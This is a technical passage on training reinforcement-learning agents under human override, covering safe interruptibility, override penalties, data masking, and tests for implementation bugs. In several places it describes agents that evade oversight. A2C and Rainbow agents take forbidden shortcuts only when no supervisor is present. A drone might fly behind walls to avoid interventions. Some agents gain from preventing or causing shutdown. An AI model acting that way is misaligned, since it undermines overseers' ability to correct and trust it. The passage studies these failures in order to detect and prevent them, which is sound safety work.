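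One experiment in Langlois and Everitt's appendix is a reason for caution. It tested REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, on a one-step task with three actions worth 1, 0 and −1. The software inverted the agent's preferences by carrying out an action less often the more probable the policy made it. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa settled on the 1-point action and averaged −0.46. The evolution strategy gave the worst action a probability of 65 per cent and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE split its choices almost evenly between the two better actions and averaged −0.54. Langlois and Everitt leave the explanation to future work. The result doesn't contradict the comparison, because the software responded to the policy's own probabilities, which the derivation of the mask rules out, but it does show that policy gradients can differ from all four of the other algorithms.

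### The guarantees need the mistakes to happen

The proofs for Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa assume that training tries every action in every state infinitely often. Without overrides, an agent can meet this condition by occasionally choosing at random, but overrides may keep random proposals, such as holding straight in front of the lorry, from ever reaching the environment. Langlois and Everitt point out that no general rule for choosing actions solves this, because the gate may block whatever the agent proposes.

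Orseau and Armstrong solve this problem by requiring the system to ignore some interruptions. In one of their schedules, the probability of obeying at step $t$ is $\theta_t = 1 - c/\log t$, where $c$ is a constant between 0 and 1. With $c = 1$, the system would ignore about 14 per cent of interruptions after 1,000 steps and about 7 per cent after a million. In *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) use similar schedules for several agents. They note that these schedules cover the worst case, in which an operator tries to interrupt at every step. In practice, the probability of obeying could rise faster.

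That may be acceptable for the warehouse robot, which would only get wet. For the car, it means hitting the lorry in 7 of every 100 emergencies. The proofs also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, so a wrecked car would have to be able to return to the road. Theory therefore guarantees indifference mainly for overrides that people can skip without serious damage. When people step in to prevent such damage, an algorithm such as Q-learning still doesn't use the person's later actions in its targets, but it isn't guaranteed to learn the right policy.

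The proofs cover agents that keep a separate estimate for each state and action. El Mhamdi and colleagues warn that a neural network may overfit to the states that interruptions push the agent into. They suggest training more often on experience from long uninterrupted stretches, but they didn't test this.

### Penalising overrides

Wang and colleagues welcome the incentive to avoid overrides. Their expert prevents the drone's collisions, so the drone can learn to avoid obstacles only by learning to avoid interventions. They therefore treat an intervention as a failure and subtract 5 points on every overridden step. The value function passes this penalty back to earlier steps, where the drone can still change course.

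In the lorry example, a penalty of 5 on a single overridden step lowers the return for keeping speed from 10 to $1 + 0.9 \times (10 - 5) = 5.5$. Braking has a return of 9, so the policy now learns to brake. The penalty must exceed about 1.1 to make braking the better choice.

The 10-point penalty in Wu and colleagues' article applies only once per takeover, on its first step. The two rules discourage different behaviour. Three one-step corrections cost 15 points under Wang and colleagues' rule and 30 under the other. A single takeover of twenty steps costs 100 and 10. Charging per step therefore steers the agent mainly away from trouble that takes long to put right, and charging at the start steers it away from frequent corrections. At the drone's ten commands a second, a one-second takeover costs 50 points, twice the penalty for a collision in the same simulation. (A collision also ends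 the flight and with it all later rewards.)

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) goes further and uses overrides as the only reward. The agent's last step before an override gets −1, and every other step gets 0. An off-policy algorithm then learns from all the data, including the person's actions. As in *Res-HIL*, the penalty applies to an action the agent chose.

They defend this design by arguing that people can often recognise a mistake without knowing how best to correct it. For example, a safety driver may slam on the brakes just before a collision. An imitation loss would teach the car to brake hard at the last moment, while RLIF teaches it to avoid getting into that position. Luo and colleagues also derive a limit on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one. This limit depends on the better of two policies, the one the person follows when acting and the one they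 judge the robot against. Suppose the best possible return is 100, the person's standard is worth 95 and their own driving is worth 60. RLIF's shortfall is then at most 5 plus an error term, while the limit for DAgger is 40 plus the same kind of term. The result assumes that the person is very likely to take over whenever the robot's action falls clearly below the standard, and rarely does so otherwise.

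The experiments confirm that the timing of overrides matters. In simulation, Luo and colleagues compared supervisors who usually stepped in when the agent's action was clearly worse than their own with supervisors who stepped in at random. A score of 100 matches a reference expert's performance, and each figure is an average over supervisors of three skill levels.

| Simulated task | RLIF, overrides follow bad actions | RLIF, random overrides | HG-DAgger |
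|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating a pen in a robot hand | 77.8 | 35.1 | 54.0 |
| Walking on two legs | 103.8 | 67.1 | 36.8 |
| Hopping | 108.5 | 90.9 | 48.7 |

With random overrides, RLIF did worse than imitation on the pen task, and its results on the walking task varied enormously between runs. The final policies were also worse when the supervisors judged the robot's actions less accurately.

Real people fit neither model exactly. *Q-OIL* found that they react to stalled progress rather than to single bad actions, so the step before a takeover may be no worse than the ten before it. The critic can assign some of the blame to those earlier steps, because it learns that they tend to lead to a penalty. In Luo and colleagues' tests with a human operator, a real robot arm learned within 20 minutes to insert a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres, and succeeded in every test. It also learned to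 unfold a cloth with 95 per cent success. So the method can work with human timing, at least on short tasks where the operator watches closely.

With no task reward, however, any behaviour that the supervisor does not override is optimal. A robot that stands still earns 0, the highest possible score, unless the supervisor overrides it for doing nothing.

### When to penalise and when to aim for indifference

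A penalty for overrides is right when an override is evidence of a mistake, the agent will later work alone, and it can avoid overrides only by doing the task better. Wang and colleagues' simulation meets these conditions. The simulated expert doesn't need to see the drone, so the drone can't avoid overrides by hiding behind a wall. Its collision-free unsupervised flights suggest that it had learned to fly well and not merely to avoid interventions.

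If a human operator has to see the drone to intervene, and so intervenes less often when a wall blocks the view, a penalty for interventions makes flying behind walls more attractive. The intervention rate would then fall, which would look like progress even if the drone flew no better.

Indifference is right when overrides happen for reasons outside the task, such as rain, maintenance or an emergency elsewhere, and when people need to remain able to step in. Penalizing the warehouse robot for being shut down would only give it more reason to stay indoors. Indifference also removes the incentive to seek rescue, because an indifferent agent values each choice as if no one would step in.

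Q-learning ignores the supervisor's later actions, but it still learns from an override penalty because the penalty is part of the reward. Leike and colleagues tested something similar in a world where the agent can observe whether a supervisor is present and loses 30 points for taking a shortcut only if one is. Both A2C and Rainbow learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was absent. The agent was punished for entering a forbidden cell, not for being overridden, but an override penalty creates the same difference between watched and unwatched episodes. This matters for intermittent supervision like that in Wu and colleagues' study, if anything in the agent's input reveals whether someone is watching.

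One system may need to penalise some overrides and ignore others. Suppose a safety driver takes over to avoid a lorry that the car should have avoided by itself, and takes over again when a police officer waves the car to the side of the road. If the log records the reason for each takeover, training can penalise the first and ignore the second.

Sometimes neither rule is enough. Orseau and Armstrong mention a robot that people switch off every night at 2 a.m. It shouldn't resist, but a robot that is indifferent to being switched off might be carrying something fragile when they do it. People would want the robot to prepare for the interruption, and Orseau and Armstrong suspect that this may need a completely different solution.

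### Removing interrupted steps from the data

A designer who wants indifference might delete every overridden step before training. El Mhamdi and colleagues studied when this works, starting from a problem with two cars. Adam's car drives in front of Bob's on a road too narrow for overtaking. Both cars earn reward for arriving quickly and lose some for getting too close to the car ahead. Adam often takes control and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't brake when Bob's car is close behind because he fears a collision. Bob's car therefore learns to drive too close, because the small penalty for closeness is less than the reward it would lose from the delay. If Adam later needs to brake on a snowy bend, he can't do so safely.

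Bob never touches his own controls, so his car's override flag is always 0. Masking each car's own overrides would therefore not change what Bob's car learns.

El Mhamdi and colleagues use a different definition of safety for such groups, because one agent's best policy depends on what the others do. Their "dynamic safe interruptibility" requires that agents still try every action in every state, and that interruptions don't change what an agent learns from a given state and action. Agents that observe everyone's actions can meet both requirements with an ordinary rule such as Q-learning. If Bob's car observed that Adam's car had braked, it could attribute the delay to the braking.

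Independent learners, which know only their own actions, fail even in a simple game. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and both earn a point if their choices match. Suppose the second agent prefers 1 and picks 0 only one time in ten, by random exploration. When the first agent plays 0, it earns a point 10 per cent of the time. If a supervisor then forces the second agent to play 1 in nine steps out of ten, the first agent's 0 earns a point only 1 per cent of the time. The first agent's estimate for that action falls because the other agent is being interrupted, which the first agent can't observe.

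Deleting steps restores the guarantee if every agent receives a signal showing whether anyone was interrupted. The software removes every step on which the signal shows an interruption, and on the remaining steps the first agent's 0 again earns a point 10 per cent of the time. In the road example, Bob's car would discard every step on which Adam was braking.

The choice of which steps to delete must not depend on their outcome. Suppose turning right at a junction leads to a clear road nine times out of ten and to a lorry the other time. If the software deletes every step that ends with the person reaching for the wheel, the lorry disappears from the data and the turn looks perfectly safe. El Mhamdi and colleagues avoid this bias by assuming that, given the state and the actions, an interruption doesn't depend on what happens next. Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted stretches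 can introduce bias.

Unlike the mask, deletion also removes the data from the critic's training. Under El Mhamdi and colleagues' theory, a single Q-learning agent doesn't need this, because Q-learning already meets their definition if it explores enough. Deletion is more useful for a critic that estimates only the value of states, which would otherwise learn how well the car does with the person's help.

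Deleting overridden steps works only if each record can be used independently. Removing one transition from a replay buffer leaves the others intact, but PPO calculates returns along a whole drive. If the software cuts out twenty overridden steps around a lorry and joins the ends, the car appears to jump from approaching the lorry to the clear road beyond it, and the actions before the override get credit for the rewards after it.

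### Ending the return at the takeover

The designer can instead keep the agent's steps and change what follows them in the return. The software adds up the recorded rewards until the takeover and then uses the critic's estimate of what the agent would have earned by itself. If the person takes over $k$ steps later, the advantage is

$$A_t = r_t + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{t+k-1} + \gamma^k V_\pi(s_{t+k}) - V_\pi(s_t)$$

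where $V_\pi$ estimates the return of the policy without help. Safe Sarsa does something similar after every single step. For the warehouse robot, a trip outside that ends in a shutdown would get the value of an ordinary trip, and carrying boxes would again be worth more than sorting them.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, gives a similar summary of Orseau and Armstrong's idea, in which the agent should update after an interruption as if it had received exactly the reward it expected. An overridden step would then produce no prediction error to pass back to earlier steps. For the earlier steps, this has the same effect as ending the return at $V_\pi(s_{t+k})$.

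The lorry example shows how much depends on this estimate. Braking is worth 9, and the table gives the return for keeping speed instead.

| What follows the takeover in the return | Return for keeping speed | What the policy learns |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded rewards | 10.0 | keep speed |
| Recorded rewards with a penalty of 5 | 5.5 | brake |
| Accurate estimate for the car alone (−18.4) | −15.6 | brake |
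| Untested estimate (12) | 11.8 | keep speed |
| Nothing | 1.0 | brake |

The accurate estimate gives the correct value for a car that will drive alone. But the critic needs data on how the policy fares next to the lorry, and the person prevents it from getting any. If the critic estimates only the value of states, training it on the mixed data doesn't help, because it will learn the value of 10 that the person's driving produces. Ending the return at the takeover therefore works best where the agent often acts without interruption, as in the warehouse, and worst where the person always steps in. A penalty works best in the second case, because it uses the person's decision to take over as a substitute for the missing crash.

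Counting no reward after the takeover also teaches the policy to brake in this example, but only because the car would otherwise collect positive rewards. In *ROVE*, most steps give a reward of −1. If the robot needs 50 more steps to finish, continuing adds about −50 to its return, while a takeover that ends the return adds nothing. The robot would learn to get itself overridden. Leike and colleagues make the same point about off switches. If a shutdown is worth exactly 0, the agent gains by preventing it when it expects positive rewards and by causing it when it expects negative ones. ALOE avoids this problem by labelling the stretch before a takeover as a failure, as long as the failure is scored lower than carrying on.

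Another proposal, which Leike and colleagues attribute to Riedl and Harrison (2017), is to let the interrupted episode continue in a simulation. The car could then hit the lorry without damage, and the critic would get the data it lacks, as long as the simulation correctly predicts what the real car would have done.

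## Errors in applying the mask, and tests that reveal them

The mask is a single multiplication, but it works only if the flags are on the right steps and the factor multiplies the right parts of the loss. A program with a faulty mask usually keeps running but produces a worse policy. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons on training language models, mentions a masking bug that silently ruined a fine-tuning run. Comparable reports about robots under human supervision are rare. Experiments have measured how much harm it does to mishandle partly overridden action sequences, but most of the other errors are deduced from the equations.

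### Flags that arrive late

On Wang and colleagues' real drone, up to 0.3 or 0.4 seconds passed between an observation and the resulting decision. Wang and colleagues blame mainly the software that calculated depth and position from the camera images, and they don't report a delay in the override flag. If the flag had reached the log 0.4 seconds late, however, it would have been four steps behind at ten commands a second. For a takeover that lasts one second, from step 10 to step 19, the log would then look like this:

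| Steps | In control | Logged flag | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–13 | person | 0 | policy loss credits the policy with the person's actions |
| 14–19 | person | 1 | correct |
| 20–23 | agent | 1 | mask drops the policy's actions, and the imitation loss treats them as the person's |

Eight flags are wrong, and the person's first four actions, 40 per cent of their total, enter the policy loss. In a takeover of 0.4 seconds, all of the person's actions would enter it. If overrides carry a penalty, the returns for those first four actions include the penalties that follow, so training can make the start of the correction less likely.

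A mislabelled action can also have an unusually strong effect. If the policy draws its actions from a normal distribution, the gradient with respect to the mean is proportional to the distance between the action and the mean. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the policy's own actions typically lie about 0.1 from the mean, so a human correction 0.5 away produces a gradient five times as large for the same advantage.

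The safest fix is for the program that selects the command to write the flag into the same record. If the flag comes from a separate device, the software needs timestamps to align it with the command. *TORL-VLA* (2026), a system that trains a robot arm with touch sensors in its fingertips, aligns its data this way at 20 steps a second. For sensors that report faster, it uses the last measurement before each decision.

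An engineer can find the delay from a log of both the proposed and the executed actions, which should match wherever the flag is 0. The engineer shifts the flags one step at a time and counts the mismatches, and the shift with the fewest is the likely delay. If the delay varies, the program can exclude a few steps on each side of every takeover from both losses, but this also discards the agent's last actions before the person stepped in.

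The person's reaction time needs no such repair, because the agent really was in control while the person was reacting.

If the camera images will be delayed in use, the training data should keep that delay too. The imitation loss should pair the person's command with the image the policy would have had at that moment, even if that image was 0.4 seconds old. At 0.2 metres a second, the speed the reward favoured in simulation, the drone moves 8 centimetres in that time, so a policy trained on up-to-date images would start its turns that much too late.

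### Flags that drop out

Software that detects a takeover from hand movement can register a release when the person is only holding still. In Wu and colleagues' driving simulator, holding still did return control to the agent, so the takeover flag was still correct. The mask fails if a switch keeps the person in control while a separate program infers the flag from hand movement.

Suppose the flag marks a step as human-controlled only when the operator moves the controls, and the operator holds a gripper still for three seconds while a part settles into place. At ten steps a second, 30 of the operator's actions are logged as the policy's. If the attempt succeeds, the policy loss rewards the policy for a pause it didn't choose. Setting the flag according to the takeover switch, or to which program sent the command, fixes this. In an existing log, many short gaps within takeovers are a sign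 of this error.

### Takeovers in the middle of an action sequence

Many recent robot policies plan a block of several actions, called a chunk, from one observation. *RLinf-VLA* (2025), a framework for training vision-language-action models, distinguishes the chunk, the atomic actions in it and the tokens that make up each action, typically one for each joint angle or direction of movement. A takeover usually replaces whole atomic actions, so the mask should be applied to each atomic action.

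Take the earlier example of a takeover at the tenth of 16 planned actions. If the policy gives each action a separate probability, the mask can keep the first nine terms:

$$L = -A_t \sum_{j=0}^{15} (1 - g_{t+j}) \log \pi_\theta(a_{t+j} \mid s_t)$$

If a single flag covered the whole chunk, a value of 0 would credit the policy with seven of the person's actions. With a value of 1, the loss would omit the nine actions that led to the takeover, and with them much of the evidence against the policy's mistakes.

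*Old Experience, New Lessons* (Li, Della Santina and Kober, 2026) measured the effect of discarding partly overridden chunks, though for an imitation loss. The robot had to pick two tomatoes from a plant and put them in a bowl. The baseline learned only from chunks in which a person controlled every step. The recordings contained 5,700 samples of human corrections and another 4,591 chunks with some human actions. Adding these chunks and masking the steps that had no human action raised the success rate from 40 to 60 per cent.

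On the real robot, that difference is only four successes in 20 attempts. In simulation, the same change matched or improved the result on all five tasks, with the largest gain from 57.9 to 71.0 per cent. Li and colleagues use the person's actions only from the start of a chunk up to the first gap. This makes sense because a person who takes over later in the chunk is reacting to something that wasn't in the observation the policy used to generate it.

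*TORL-VLA* executes actions in half-second blocks of ten and records whether the person or the policy chose each one. Its imitation loss uses the person's action as the target on human steps and a fixed robot model's suggestion on policy steps. An additional critic ends the return at a takeover, so that the policy doesn't get credit for a success that the person rescued. When the researchers removed this critic, successes across three tasks fell from 89 to about 80 out of 90.

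The additional critic's takeover rule, however, works on whole chunks and applies when a mostly autonomous chunk comes before a mostly human one. If an eight-step correction is split equally between two ten-step chunks, the person controls only 40 per cent of each, and the rule misses the takeover.

*RL Token* (2026) describes a system that plans chunks of ten actions, at 50 actions a second. To get more training data, it stores overlapping chunks, one starting at every second step. If a person takes over at step 20, the chunks starting at steps 12, 14, 16 and 18 contain actions from both controllers, and the stored records have no flag marking where control changed.

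The robot carried out the actions in these mixed chunks, so the critic can learn from them, but its estimates may be too high. Suppose a chunk of five steps straight ahead and five to the left worked because the person saw a lorry after the fifth step. A policy that plans all ten actions in advance couldn't use that observation to decide whether to turn.

Neither *RL Token* nor *TORL-VLA* masks the value term in the policy loss. Their critics give one estimate for the whole chunk rather than a sum over steps, so the overridden steps can't simply be dropped. A designer who wants a mask can give the critic the person's recorded actions at the overridden positions and the policy's current actions elsewhere. The recorded actions are fixed, so training adjusts only the policy's actions at the other positions.

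Yang and colleagues' ALOE avoids the problem by ending the autonomous recording at the takeover. Cutting recordings into pieces can leave the last chunk of a piece too short, and the software then has to pad it. *Echo* (2026), another robot-training method, masks this padding at the end of human recoveries, because a recovery may end before the task is complete and a policy that learned the padding could stop too early.

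### Masking too much or too little

The mask should apply only to the part of the policy loss that depends on reward. Multiplying the total loss by $1 - g_t$ also removes the overridden steps from the critic's training. If the drone receives a penalty of 5 on each of ten overridden steps, the penalties contribute −41.9 to the return at the start of the takeover, using the discount factor of 0.96 from Wang and colleagues. A critic trained on one-step targets can learn this only from the overridden steps. Without them, its estimate for the first overridden state might stay near zero, and the policy would get little training signal to avoid the takeover.

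Wang and colleagues therefore train their critic on all steps. In an off-policy system, masking the critic's loss on overridden steps would also prevent the critic from learning what the person's correction achieved.

Many policy losses include an entropy bonus, which encourages exploration by rewarding random choices. The bonus doesn't depend on the executed action, so it still applies to overridden steps unless the programmer masks it too. If the policy steers right with 90 per cent probability and no other term applies in that state, the bonus moves this probability towards 50 per cent. An imitation loss would oppose the bonus, but the bonus would still make the policy copy the person less closely.

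Penalties for moving away from another policy need similar care. A penalty on distance from the policy's previous version mostly holds the policy in place, but one on distance from a fixed robot model can do more harm, because that model may have suggested the action the person rejected. If the model suggests going straight and the person steers 15 degrees left, an unmasked penalty pulls the policy back towards straight. *RL Token* avoids this by storing the person's action in place of the model's suggestion, which turns the penalty into an imitation loss.

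The policy can also change on overridden steps if it shares network layers with the critic. For example, suppose the policy multiplies a shared value of 1 by 2 to get its score for steering right. The other action has a score of 0, so the probability of steering right is 88 per cent. The critic multiplies the same shared value by 3, and its estimate is 5 too low. With a learning rate of 0.01, correcting the critic raises the shared value by $0.01 \times 5 \times 3 = 0.15$. The policy's score rises to 2.3 and the probability to 91 per cent, even though the mask has removed the policy loss.

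Sharing layers can still be useful, because the critic's training may improve what both networks extract from the camera images. To prevent the side effect, a designer can block the critic's gradient at the shared layers or use separate networks. Wang and colleagues gave the drone's policy and critic the same structure but separate parameters.

### Choosing what to divide by

Training programs usually average the loss over a batch of steps. After masking, the program can divide the sum by the number of all steps or only by the number that remain. Suppose a person controlled 80 of the 100 steps in a batch, and each of the 20 autonomous steps contributes a gradient of 1. Dividing the sum of 20 by 100 gives 0.2, and dividing it by 20 gives 1, so with plain gradient descent the second choice makes the effective learning rate five times as high.

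The choice also changes the balance between the policy loss and the imitation loss. In the table, every step contributes a gradient of 1 to its own loss, and the two losses have equal weight.

| Overridden steps out of 100 | Policy term, divided by 100 | Imitation term, divided by 100 | Policy term, divided by its own steps | Imitation term, divided by its own steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
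| 10 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0 | 1 | undefined | 1 |

Dividing each loss term by the total number of steps in the batch matches the derivation of the mask, which averages over all steps and counts overridden ones as zero. The imitation term then gets less weight as the person intervenes less. Wu and colleagues divide by the whole batch in Hug-DRL, though they don't mask the value term. Dividing each term by its own number of steps keeps the balance between the terms constant, but a single autonomous step in a batch with 99 overrides then gets as much weight as 100 autonomous steps combined in a batch with no overrides.

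In the table's last row, the program would divide zero by zero. The result, "not a number", can spread to every parameter in the network. Wang and colleagues' drone trained on batches of 32 steps, with about 6,250 batches in each round of simulation. If people had controlled 80 per cent of the steps and the program had drawn steps at random, about five batches per round would have contained no autonomous step. *EgoForesight* (2026), a method for learning from noisy first-person recordings, has to exclude data for other reasons, so it averages over valid entries only. One of its loss terms vanishes when a batch has no usable examples.

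The same choice arises when a program subtracts the batch's average advantage. Suppose the 80 overridden steps have an advantage of −4, and the 20 autonomous steps are split evenly between +2 and 0. The average over all 100 is −3, and subtracting it turns the autonomous advantages into +5 and +3, so training reinforces both kinds of action. Subtracting the average of only the autonomous steps gives +1 and −1. If the gate depends only on the state, the extra reinforcement largely cancels out over many batches, but it makes each update noisier.

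### Testing the loss on recorded batches

An engineer can test the mask before the robot moves. The most direct test is to set every flag in a batch to 1 and compute the gradient of the reward term alone. This gradient must be exactly zero for every policy parameter. A program that uses $g_t$ where it should use $1 - g_t$ fails this test. With every flag at 0, the masked and ordinary losses must have the same gradient.

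The test should check the gradient, not whether the parameters change. Adam, the optimiser that Wang and colleagues used, keeps a running average of earlier gradients, so it can move the parameters even when the current gradient is zero.

Another test replaces the stored proposals on overridden steps with random or extreme values and keeps the advantages fixed. The gradient of the reward term must not change. This test can expose programs that calculate a probability for every step and apply the mask afterwards. If a probability is zero, its logarithm is infinite, and multiplying it by a mask of zero gives "not a number". Selecting the autonomous steps before the calculation prevents this.

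These two tests apply only where the designer wants to mask the policy loss. Hug-DRL, *RL Token* and *TORL-VLA* would fail the zero-gradient test because they keep the value term on overridden steps. If a person vetoes individual commands, the exact gradient also depends on the rejected proposals.

Neither test can detect a late flag, because the engineer sets the flags by hand. A scripted takeover can detect one if the software sends "full left" for exactly one second. At ten steps a second, the log should show ten overridden steps with that command. The table lists tests for the other errors and the evidence that each error does harm.

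| Error | Test | Evidence of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Late or missing flag | scripted takeover, or comparing the two logged actions | follows from the loss |
| One flag for a whole chunk | change one flag and check that only that action's term changes | robot experiments with an imitation loss |
| Critic masked too | set every flag to 1 and check that the critic still has a gradient | follows from the loss |
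| Entropy bonus or reference penalty left on | set every flag to 1 and compute each term separately | follows from the loss |
| Critic changes the policy | train only the critic and check the policy's outputs | follows from the loss |
| Unintended divisor | add 80 overridden steps to 20 autonomous ones and see whether the gradient shrinks to a fifth | follows from the loss |

### Testing the policy and the supervisor

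A program can pass all these tests and still train a policy that depends on its supervisor, as happened when the drone was trained with the mask but without imitation. Engineers therefore need to test the same policy with and without the supervisor. Wang and colleagues subtract the override penalty only from the supervised score, so collisions and completed flights are easier to compare than rewards.

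When a robot can't safely act alone, the supervisor can stop it rather than rescue the attempt. *TORL-VLA*'s full-task test counts any intervention or safety stop as a failure, even if the person could have saved the attempt. This rule may underestimate the policy if the supervisor intervenes unnecessarily. Wang and colleagues' simulated expert sometimes took over when the drone could have avoided the obstacle by itself, so the intervention rate never reached zero.

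A falling intervention rate doesn't by itself show that the policy is improving. In their tests of UniIntervene, Deng and colleagues also combined HIL-SERL with failure-aware reinforcement learning, which predicts failures and learns to recover from them. The share of steps under human control fell from 34.3 to 24.6 per cent, but the success rate also fell, from 81 to 77 per cent. Four fewer successes in 100 attempts could be chance, but the policy showed no improvement.

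The rate can also fall because the robot slows down. If a person controls 50 of 200 steps, the rate is 25 per cent. If the robot takes 400 steps and the person still controls 50, the rate falls to 12.5 per cent. Wang and colleagues guarded against this by also plotting the average length of a flight and the average time under human control.

Tired supervisors may miss mistakes, and Wu and colleagues warn that long periods of supervision exhaust people. To check for this, the engineer can stop updating the policy and have the same person supervise it at the start and end of a session, on the same mix of tasks. Since the policy hasn't changed, if they consistently intervene less often at the end, that suggests they are missing more mistakes. A rested second person can also watch the recordings and mark the moments when they would have stepped in.

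To check whether the robot is avoiding the supervisor's view, the engineer can compare its routes with and without a supervisor and record how much time it spends where the supervisor can't see it. If that time rises as the intervention rate falls, the robot may be staying out of view. The engineer can then run unsupervised tests that start in both visible and hidden areas to see whether the robot has also become better at the task.
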